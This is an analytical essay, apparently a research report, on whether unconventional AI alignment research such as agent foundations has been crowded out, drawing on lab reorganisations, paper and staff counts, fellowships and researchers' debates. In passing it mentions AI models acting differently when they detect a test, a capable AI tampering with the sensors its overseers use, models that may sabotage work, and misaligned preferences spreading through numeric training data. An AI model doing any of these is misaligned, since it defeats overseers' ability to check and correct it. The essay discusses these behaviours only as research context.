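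In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the laboratory into Microsoft AI, the much larger division that builds the company's own models. Langford describes the outlook of that division's leaders, who came from Inflection, as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He concedes that bigger models make better predictions and that the returns to scale are far more predictable than the returns to research. But in a division devoted to scaling, most of the effort goes into collecting and refining data. Langford could not get anyone there to consider his group's innovations seriously, so he left. He believes the laboratory's other founding leaders reached a similar conclusion.

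By contrast, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* announced in an update of 14 September that the laboratory would pursue the "same goal" in its new home, and the page still promises to publish research and contribute to open-source software. Mustafa Suleyman, the former head of Inflection, told Fortune (2025) that he wanted a team culture focused on the absolute frontier of AI research. Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026), a message sent to staff in March, gave the model builders several aims, including effects on products, lower costs and "the next set of research breakthroughs".

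These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft can continue research on agents, which it expects to sell, while dropping the work on new architectures that Langford cared about most. EconoTimes points out that he does not specify whether "over" refers to the group he helped organise or to the whole laboratory. It also found that Ece Kamar was still listed as the laboratory's director in mid-November, though the listing may have been out of date. Most likely, some of the research moved, some stopped, and several of the people who had protected it left.

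Langford makes an economic argument. He cites experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance suggesting that a variant of the full-bandwidth transformer might match a standard model twice its size. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on training and running models. A method that halved this cost would save $5 billion a year, so even a 5 percent chance of success would be worth $250 million a year, far more than a small team is likely to cost. But the published tests used models with only a billion adjustable settings, and the advantage may disappear in much larger models. Langford also co-wrote the paper reporting these tests. His former managers may have been impatient, or they may have judged the odds to be much worse than 5 percent.

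He could have gone back to Microsoft Research, which still exists, but he did not want to do research that had "no path to real use" at the company. A protected laboratory can therefore lose exploratory researchers even if nobody interferes with them. PARC had much the same problem with the personal computer. The lack of a path to use would matter less to an agent foundations researcher who never expected a company to use the work soon.

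### Google DeepMind and Discovery Loop

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, stepped down as its head to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to Pichai and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He alone now decides how to divide people and computing power between exploratory research and a product that was months late.

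Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One said that when something is failing, Google usually responds with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Google denied that power was moving to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The change may have been smaller than it looked, since Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been looking after the Gemini models "for a while".

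Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left on the day of the announcement with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop. A Google spokesperson said his move and Hassabis's were not connected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Jacobs and Dean describe the new company's mission as automating machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, sells it computing services and will collaborate with it on research.

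*Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff by 2 December. That is about $28 million per person, and the company has not yet announced a product for general sale. Google has left Discovery Loop to find its own business and will share in the profits if the company succeeds. Xerox also took stakes in ventures that its researchers founded, but it judged many of them by the standards of the copier business.

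Exploration of this kind is well funded in 2026, and a researcher with Dean's reputation can leave a large company and get more freedom. But the investors are paying for research that makes AI more capable. Automated experiments might one day make alignment research cheaper too, though Dean's announcement doesn't mention alignment. A theorist with an unconventional alignment agenda could not expect similar backing from investors, because the work would not produce anything to sell.

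The reasons people gave for leaving Google also do not fit well with the idea that they left simply because research was being crowded out. Employees told Nolan about generous offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, exhaustion from 60-hour weeks, and the hope of getting rich by joining a company before it went public. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. His reason for leaving was not that Google had narrowed its safety research, though a tally of departures would still include his as a loss to that research.

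### Why news is a poor sample

News coverage of departures can be misleading because research groups that simply continue their work go unreported. Suppose AI companies had 100 research groups and closed five of them a year. Reporters would have a closure to write about roughly every ten weeks, even though 95 percent of the groups survived each year. If the number of groups doubled and the closure rate stayed the same, there would be twice as many closures to report, and readers might think the industry was retreating from research when it was actually doing more.

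The sources are not a random sample either. Nolan spoke to three current DeepMind employees and one former one. Langford wrote after leaving a job he no longer enjoyed, and Microsoft and Google had obvious reasons to stress continuity. The cases also have no comparison group. Both 2026 reorganisations happened at companies trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the effect of competition cannot be separated from that of an ageing industry.

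These cases show that a company can break up an exploratory group within three years of founding it, even during an industry boom, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common. A better method would be to list every research group at the main AI companies in, say, January 2023, including those that nobody wrote about, and find out what had happened to each by the end of 2026.

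### Safety work that grew

Some safety programmes have expanded in the same period. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, according to Anthropic. Fellows work for four months with a mentor from the company and get about $15,000 a month for computing power. Over 65 percent have published work from the fellowship, and over 35 percent of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time.

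One project in Anthropic's fellows programme found that a model could pass on a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another model through training data that consisted only of numbers. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, but only if both models had the same starting point. Few people would have predicted this, so company programmes do produce exploratory research. But Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, which have to be empirical and fit the company's priorities. Fellows also have only four months, which in the terms of Manso's model leaves them little time to benefit from what they learn in a failed first attempt. These limits leave almost no room for agent foundations, though fellows can still run surprising experiments on current models.

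Anthropic also slowed part of its main business. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

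The decision is evidence against the idea that a listed company must always put speed first. It also went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, after reading in Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not pace itself alone. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller experiments continue. Six weeks is enough time to fix known weaknesses in a model or its security, but far too little for an unconventional research agenda to produce anything usable. The decision therefore puts safety ahead of speed, but it does not give exploratory safety research any priority over conventional safety research.

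### Research that stays inside

AI companies have become more secretive about how they build their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, along with a stricter approval process. OpenAI had benefited greatly from the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

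Under such rules, a fall in a company's publications could mean that it had stopped exploring or that its exploration had become valuable. For example, Dean reports that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated rounds of experiments and has begun to share early results with a small group of other companies. Outsiders cannot tell from this how much of the work is new science and how much is tuning. Microsoft has at least made a promise that people can check. AI Frontiers' researchers published papers in August 2026 on the full-bandwidth transformer and on an improved training algorithm, and anyone can see whether more follow.

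Safety research should be easier to publish, because companies lose less when rivals copy it. The published work of Anthropic's fellows fits this. The exceptions are findings that embarrass somebody or reveal how a company trains its models. One DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that managers had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a competitor. A person close to the company said that DeepMind did not block papers about security flaws. An unpublished alignment method protects only the people affected by that company's models, and outside researchers can't check whether it works.

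## Counts of AI and safety papers, people and projects

Counts of papers, staff and projects cover far more of the field than news reports about AI companies, which cover a handful of research groups, mostly ones that close or lose people. But most of these counts measure a topic's share of research better than its amount, so a steady agenda in a fast-growing field can appear to be shrinking.

### The range of topics in AI

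*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) tested whether AI research as a whole had become less varied. The researchers downloaded 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before publication, and picked out those on AI. A program then grouped words that tend to appear in the same abstracts into topics, such as recommendation systems or automated theorem proving. More than 550 topics remained after the researchers discarded those made up of generic academic phrases.

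They measured diversity in three ways. Balance measures how evenly the papers are spread across topics. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the field by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

Suppose a field has 300 papers, with 100 each on vision, language and logic. The distance between vision and language is 0.2, and logic is 0.8 from both. The Rao-Stirling score is (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8)/9 = 0.20. The field then grows to 1,000 papers, with 450 on vision, 450 on language and still 100 on logic. The score falls to 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.11, even though the number of logic papers hasn't changed. The Weitzman score stays the same.

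Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose quickly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and levelled off from about 2017. Some versions of the measures then declined slightly. The result held up in several checks, including a different way of finding topics and a sample with the same number of papers from each year. This pattern is better evidence that AI research stopped becoming more varied than that it narrowed. Klinger and colleagues warn that relative measures may understate the range of ideas in a growing community.

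They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without a company author. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, search and hardware, and did relatively little work on symbolic methods, health or ethics.

The comparison of individual organisations is weaker. It covers 188 companies, universities and other bodies with at least 75 AI papers each, and adjusts for how much each one published. On the two measures that take account of topics' shares, companies were narrower in all twelve versions of the estimate, but the difference was clearly distinct from zero in only three. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the narrowest organisations. Their close work with companies may have influenced their choice of topics, but the study cannot show that it did.

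### Who does the research

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson showed that industry had pulled far ahead of universities in people and computing power. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. University researchers would have found it increasingly hard to test unusual ideas on a leading model.

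Both studies describe AI before ChatGPT. Industry still led in 2024, when companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable models, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. No equally direct update exists on the diversity of topics.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent comparison of output. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Each institution received credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a company with two of the four authors got half a paper. By this measure the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22.

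Even these figures understate OpenAI's influence. The data omitted its main paper on training language models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers in the data had about 17,700 in total. Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's publishing restrictions may explain part of its fall, which would make counts of papers less reliable.

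### Safety papers

Safety research has grown much faster than AI research as a whole. A count released in 2026 used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. The model assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract: the safety of advanced AI, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

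| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The boom in AI has therefore not pushed safety out of the main conferences, but the safety papers are concentrated on a few topics. Of the 2,328 accepted over the whole period, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training. Another 298 were on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail) and 286 on red-teaming. Only 27, or 1.2 percent, were on agent foundations.

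The total of 27 agent foundations papers is consistent with either growth or decline. Conferences accepted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023 and 2,113 after that. If agent foundations had a constant share of 1.2 percent, it grew roughly tenfold, from two or three papers in the first period to about 24 in the second. If 20 of its 27 papers came in the first period, its output fell to seven and its share fell from about 9 percent to 0.3 percent. Distinguishing between these cases would require yearly figures for the topic.

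Conference papers are also a poor guide to how actively people pursue a topic. The count includes only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to sabotage it, although Anthropic has a control team and the non-profit Redwood Research specialises in control. It includes five on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. If well-staffed agendas barely appear at conferences, the scarcity of agent foundations papers there is weak evidence of neglect.

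Counts of arXiv papers do not depend on which papers conference reviewers accept. *A genealogy of AI safety*, published in July 2026, searched arXiv for a set of safety phrases and counted each paper once. The total rose almost elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. A separate search for interpretability papers rose more than ninefold over the same years, from 69 to 657. Interpretability therefore grew roughly as fast as safety research in general, so its prominence in 2025 did not come from outgrowing other safety research during those years.

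Keyword searches work badly for agent foundations because the field is old, but its name is fairly new and hardly appears in papers before 2024. A search could show the agenda growing when researchers had only started using the label. Wording also affects counts for larger topics, such as interpretability. When that search included the word "interpretability" on its own, it picked up so much ordinary machine learning that dropping the word cut the count severalfold.

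A method can also leave the safety literature because it has succeeded. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 papers on training with human feedback and related techniques in 2021, and 1,777 in 2025. By then these techniques were a standard part of making any commercial language model, and many people working on them no longer thought of their work as safety research.

### What companies leave out

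Of the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. After adjusting for authorship, these made up a larger share of the companies' papers (about 16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). The companies' safety work was most influential on alignment and on testing models before release, which fits the idea that they favour methods they can use on their own products.

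However, the research that Strauss and colleagues consider neglected is very different from agent foundations. It covers what happens after AI systems are released, including medical and financial uses, misinformation, and chatbots that flatter or persuade people. Only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers dealt with these areas. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also a concern with existential risk that they think has drawn attention toward speculative future dangers. In their view, alignment research is part of what crowds out the work they consider neglected.

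People who want more mathematics and people who want more studies of users could thus both accuse a company of narrowing its safety research. Investigating post-release harms doesn't pose the same difficulty as agent foundations, since much of the evidence is already in the companies' records. Companies may avoid publishing on these harms because the findings could lead to lawsuits or discourage customers. This problem is different from the drift away from uncertain research that March described, and giving researchers more time or freedom would not solve it.

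The categories depend on who sorts the papers. Strauss and colleagues had a language model divide safety papers into eight groups, none of which was for agent foundations. They used two other models to estimate what share of the papers on testing dealt substantially with AI already in use. The estimates fell between 15 and 35 percent, and both models left many papers unclassified. An error of that size hardly changes the count for a topic as big as interpretability, but it could easily double the count for a topic with 27 papers or reduce it to zero.

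### People

Staff numbers show more directly whether anyone is still working on an agenda. A 2025 estimate, compiled mainly from organisations' websites, counted about 620 full-time technical safety researchers, roughly twice the estimate of about 300 for 2022. The 2025 estimate assigns each organisation to one main topic. Active groups listed under agent foundations had eight people, or 1.3 percent of the total, which is very close to the topic's share of conference papers. Groups listed under interpretability had about 120.

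These numbers are rough. The list puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability, although the company has about a dozen other safety teams. It includes one non-profit twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It also mostly leaves out people who study safety at universities or companies without calling themselves AI safety researchers.

The total depends heavily on who is counted as a safety researcher. The list has 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone, because it includes the teams at most AI companies that adjust models after their initial training. Adding 500 people to the total would cut the agent foundations share from 1.3 to about 0.7 percent, even though the number of people working on agent foundations would stay the same.

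Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of employees at each of five leading developers, and less than 1 percent at one of them. It also estimates that between 10 and 50 people work on unlearning (removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model). Even this narrow, conventional agenda probably has more full-time researchers than agent foundations.

New organisations have also multiplied. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, though it covers recent years more thoroughly than early ones. In an industry shakeout, the number of organisations would fall. But many of the new groups have one to five people and specialise in interpretability, AI security or monitoring models' written reasoning. The number of organisations can rise quickly while most of them pursue versions of the same few agendas.

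### Fellowships and abandoned agendas

Fellowships give an early sign of where the field is heading, since they train many of its future researchers. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected projects from four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled them by theme. A list of projects mostly reflects what mentors want to supervise, though Garg treats each project as a bet on what new researchers should learn. If an experienced theorist stops taking students, a project disappears from the list even if as many applicants want it as before.

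SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors for three months of part-time research, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, its largest round so far, and included biosecurity for the first time. Such growth lowers the share of projects on agent foundations even if their number stays the same. But MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* still lists theory as one of seven tracks for winter 2027, alongside tracks such as governance, security and field-building.

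Surveys of agendas can include work that has no conference papers or fellows. For its 2025 survey, Arb Research went through every alignment paper on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss unfinished ideas. The survey also tracks work that did not succeed. But Arb spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so an agenda that a few people were pursuing quietly could look abandoned.

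Conventional projects are sometimes abandoned too. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can name, because its own tests had produced disappointing results. Researchers at many organisations had been working on the tool. The team moved to other kinds of interpretability. A list of discontinued agendas would not distinguish this case from agendas that lost their funding unless it recorded the reasons.

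### Dilution and shrinkage

The counts are much stronger evidence that unconventional alignment research has been diluted than that it has shrunk. The 2025 staff list includes groups working on all four unconventional agendas described at the start: agent foundations, singular learning theory, heuristic explanations and Steven Byrnes's work on human social instincts. It also gives the years when groups opened and closed, which allows a rough comparison with 2022.

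| Group | Agenda | Staff in 2022 | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Agent foundations | 10 | 0 |
| Dovetail Research | Agent foundations | 5 | 5 |
| CORAL | Agent foundations | 2 | 2 |
| Orthogonal | Agent foundations | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment Research Center | Heuristic explanations | 4 | 4 |
| Timaeus | Singular learning theory | 0 | 8 |
| Steven Byrnes | Human social instincts | 1 | 1 |
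| All seven | | 22 | 21 |
| All technical safety research | | about 300 | about 620 |

The number of people fell only slightly, but their share of the field fell from about 7 percent to about 3 percent. The list has only one staff figure for each group, so the comparison reflects groups opening and closing but misses any growth or decline within them. The list also leaves out university mathematicians and people working alone on grants. Including a few missing researchers could turn the small decrease in number into an increase, but it would take more than 20 to restore the share to 7 percent.

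The event records in *A genealogy of AI safety* show the same pattern over a longer period. Foundations and strategy, a group that includes agent foundations and forecasting, accounted for 67 percent of recorded events from 2005 to 2013 (six of nine) and 6 percent from 2024 to mid-2026 (about five of 82, not counting grants). The group's share fell by a factor of eleven, but its number of events stayed about the same even though the second period was much shorter.

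Much of the growth came from outside the established safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. The search misses some links, but most of the new authors were probably general machine-learning researchers who had taken up safety. They lowered agent foundations' share without taking anybody away from it. They may still have affected it indirectly, for example by changing what reviewers and employers expect of a safety paper.

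There is some evidence that agent foundations itself has shrunk. Staff at the listed groups fell from 17 to eight, entirely because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit where much of this work began, turned to communications and policy in 2024. Timaeus offset most of this loss in the total, but it works on singular learning theory, a different agenda that is much closer to interpretability. The stable total would therefore be little reassurance to someone who thinks agent foundations is essential.

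The loss of one organisation is not enough to establish a trend, and the list does not include what the group's former staff did next. Some may have continued the same research elsewhere, and others may have lost faith in it. Some may also have taken better-paid jobs at AI companies, and only those moves would count as crowding out.

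## What alignment researchers report about being crowded out

Alignment researchers have argued at length about why people leave an agenda. Most of this debate is on LessWrong, a discussion website where much of the field's informal writing appears. The researchers know things that staff lists and paper counts don't record, such as which projects a manager discouraged and what a rival job paid. But they also compete with each other for money, recruits and standing, and nearly all of those quoted here work on, fund or publicly favour one of the agendas in dispute.

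### Wentworth's streetlight

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of agents and concepts, published *The Field of AI Alignment*. It opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers choose their problems this way.

His main explanation is a selection model with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI models argue and a person judges. He soon gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. It is very hard to measure whether Bob's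 results make anyone safer, so their effect on safety has little influence on who stays.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 60 percent of those on hard problems give up, compared with 10 percent of those on easy ones. After three years, about three people are left on hard problems and 36 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50 percent to 8 percent. This result does not depend on how important the problems are, and Wentworth accepts that the easy ones might be the right ones to work on.

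Alice leaves because she correctly judges her own progress, and she would give that reason if asked. Nobody outbids her funder or cuts her grant. A field could lose a whole agenda through reasonable departures like hers, and anyone who interviewed the people who left would get the impression that the agenda had failed on its merits.

Wentworth treats AI companies as a special case of the same selection. He imagines a chief executive, Sam, who wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks racing is incompatible with alignment, and Paul, whose views might just allow racing. Sam adopts Paul's view, and his company then changes it to favor racing even more. The names point to Sam Altman, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center.

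Wentworth also describes how a newcomer notices that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, sees no way to start on that problem, turns back to something easier within seconds, and justifies the choice later. He would recruit people with roughly the technical range of a physics postdoc, who he says tend to see a way to start, and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

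The post assumes that the field is looking in the wrong place and refers doubters to other essays. Its account of the reflex is also nearly impossible to refute, because any reason a researcher gives for choosing an easier problem can count as a rationalisation.

Leo Gao, then at OpenAI, agreed that much conventional alignment work focuses on what is easiest to study, but replied that most work in any field is poor and a few people make progress anyway. He compared Wentworth to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks for years as shallow pattern matching. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work attracts attention. Gao replied that attention had been a bad guide in capability research too, since many academics disliked GPT-2 when it came out. Their views on interpretability ended up fairly close. Wentworth thought it might plausibly handle the core problems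 if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

A later review attached to *The Field of AI Alignment* was harsher. The reviewer thought much of the supposed streetlighting was researchers sensibly prioritising problems they can solve, and said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of researchers in the MATS fellowship. But the reviewer accepted that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy.

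Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, gave the most telling reply. He had good reason to welcome the post, because he thinks mathematical approaches are neglected and might be crucial. But he called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly, and said that theory might arrive too late, or fail, while conventional methods succeed.

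### Ngo's history of pragmatic alignment

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI, and is now an independent writer and researcher. In *What just happened?* (2026), he describes how alignment research became what he calls "pragmatic". He means that people came to accept almost any project as alignment work if somebody could argue that it would do good, and that colleagues almost never challenged such arguments in public.

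Ngo's history starts with MIRI, which in 2015 chose problems by asking what researchers couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. Christiano then argued that people might build AGI with ordinary deep learning, without any new insight into intelligence, and that researchers should work out how to align such a system. Ngo thinks events have supported this prediction. By about 2018, Christiano, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving each had a proposal for scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), with Irving proposing debate.

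All three then worked on training models with human feedback, which they justified as a first step. According to Ngo, the next step rarely followed. He knows of only two attempts at more principled work on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither made much progress.

The first step was very useful to the companies. OpenAI's human graders preferred answers from a model trained on feedback to answers from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing group METR, told Ngo the gap was probably inflated because the model had trained on graders' preferences. At DeepMind, Irving led work on a similar system called Sparrow, and Demis Hassabis later said that a real chatbot needed the technique. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant, a predecessor of Claude, as a way to study alignment.

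If Ngo is right, the people with long-term ideas stayed in alignment but spent their time on the work that produced results soonest, so theory received less attention in a way that a count of alignment researchers would not have shown. This would be the drift toward exploitation that March described.

Ngo admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once voted down a post criticizing the field's silence because he feared alienating the company. But much of his case depends on inferring other people's motives years later, and he has withdrawn one accusation against Dario Amodei after seeing new evidence. He also overstates how little of the later work was done. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested weak models as supervisors of strong ones, and Anthropic now has a scalable oversight team. Ngo expects most such work to improve current models without making much stronger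 ones safe. He prefers agent foundations, which he thinks is going very well.

Sam Marks, who leads that Anthropic team, defended the order in which the research happened. He argued that researchers who skip the simple method can't tell whether a complicated one adds anything. If debate seemed to work, for example, the gain might come entirely from the human labels it used. Marks also thinks that Ngo overestimates people's ability to recognise progress by argument, and that practical uses are a good way to find out which insights are real. He wanted an account of the benefits as well as the harms. He pointed out that current models could do far more damage than they do, and that they write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor. Ngo replied that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and attributed most of the good news to luck.

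Marks has an obvious stake, but he admitted two things that an advocate for his employer might have left out. He thinks it basically inevitable that alignment progress speeds up commercialisation. He also publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more valuable and he would have to fight colleagues to release it.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gave one of the few first-hand reports of an unconventional group losing out. At a retreat in early 2023, the group's members discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write out their thinking. They published none of this and went on studying the theory of agents made up of other agents. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money. Kulveit believes that if it had pursued the capability ideas, it would probably have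 grown and made its members richer and better known. Since the start of 2026, its funding has increased and it has been growing reasonably fast.

Kulveit also argued that people rarely decide to do harm for money, because their beliefs shift until the rewarded work seems harmless or even helpful. A researcher who moved to a company for the pay might therefore sincerely report having moved because the work there was better, and this possibility weakens everyone's testimony, including Kulveit's own.

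Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued that companies will solve any problem that managers and politicians can plainly see, so outsiders should spend the time before that on problems that are harder to explain. A reply pointed out that a problem may be plain enough for a company to start work on it long before it is plain enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution, and that early work on visible problems is still useful in that interval.

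People disagree even about who has prestige in the community. One commenter complained that the community celebrates people who join AI companies and later leave, but ignores those who never joined, such as the agent foundations researcher Scott Garrabrant. Oliver Habryka, who heads the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that in his circle Garrabrant is very well respected and working at an AI company hurts a person's reputation. Both may be accurately describing the people they know.

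### Braun and Shlegeris on ambition

In a May 2026 exchange, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote that he wished the typical safety researcher were much more ambitious, but that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to thank people who had taken risks on directions that had not worked out, or not yet, but gave up on listing them because he couldn't choose fairly without more analysis.

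Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, asked which ambitious directions Braun was glad people had pursued. Shlegeris approved of the Alignment Research Center's work. He thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network compute, had probably been bad for the field overall because it occupied people who could have done something else. He could not name any ambitious direction he wanted the community to encourage more. He agreed with Braun about jobs, since many of them are at AI companies, which steer people toward problems relevant to current systems, but he did not really agree about funding.

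Braun then admitted that he had conflated people who give up money and credibility for research they believe in, which might be quite incremental, with people who go after fundamental problems. His examples of ambitious work were some interpretability, deep learning theory, agent foundations and Steven Byrnes's research on human social instincts. He said that ambitious proposals are very hard for funders to evaluate because they usually lack short-term milestones.

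Shlegeris was glad about Byrnes's work but noted that Byrnes has funding. He was not excited about encouraging more people to go into deep learning theory or agent foundations, though he appreciated that people had tried agent foundations. Braun replied that he had never meant such work gets no money, and guessed that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company.

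That guess supports a narrower claim than the one Braun began with. Anyone who does safety research at a charity, including people who test current models, gives up a company salary. Showing a bias against ambition would require comparing what ambitious and unambitious researchers earn outside the companies. Braun thought the ambitious ones would earn less there too, but said he was less confident of it. A grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving joined the discussion with an estimate of about $40 million in a year for mathematical work of roughly this kind.

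Other participants discussed how funders judge such proposals. One, who had been around a lot of grantmaking but never in the room for such a decision, thought that only a few dozen people could seriously assess them, and that the 10 or 20 best judges also have strong opinions and research of their own to do. Another said that leading interpretability researchers get far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle, which suggests that funders could make better use of the available judges. A third thought that funders set a higher bar for ambitious projects and were probably right to, because good ambitious research is harder and the people who propose it tend to have less experience.

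Braun and Shlegeris's remaining disagreement was mostly about how valuable the research is. Weak incentives to enter agent foundations are appropriate if it is as unpromising as Shlegeris believes, but if Braun is right, they make the field miss some of its best chances. Neither is neutral, since Braun's specialty is on his list of ambitious work and Redwood recruits from the same pool of people.

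### Two changes of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team and MIRI have both publicly explained why they moved away from ambitious research, so readers can compare those explanations with the incentives each group faced.

The DeepMind team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders in 2025 after finding that simpler probes were better at detecting harmful requests. Late that year, the team said it was moving from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its reasons included disappointing progress and the fact that current models now behave in worrying ways that researchers can study directly, such as acting differently when they detect a test. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* described the change as "effectively pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work".

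The poor results came before the change, which favours the team's own explanation. The opinions of people with very different stakes also support it. Shlegeris, who runs a non-profit, thinks the field had put too much into this kind of research. Ngo, who distrusts company pragmatism, admires the early work on circuits inside networks but has no praise for sparse autoencoders. If a company's incentives had been the main cause, outsiders who don't share them would probably have been more inclined to defend sparse autoencoders.

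The team's broader change of direction is harder to assess, because the team now judges its methods by whether they help with tasks on today's models. A company would like that standard whatever its scientific merits, and the standard would count against any method that needed ten more years to become useful. Ngo worried that the new approach could shift from fixing models to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, though he later said he had phrased his criticism badly.

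Some academics said interpretability had also crowded out other work as it grew. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, whom Transformer quotes, joked in 2024 about why language researchers were taking it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If incentives helped inflate interest in interpretability, some of the later retreat from it was a correction.

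MIRI differs because it depended on donations and had no product to improve. When it ended its agent foundations work in 2024, its leaders explained that they thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. They did not claim to have proved the approach wrong or say that its questions no longer mattered.

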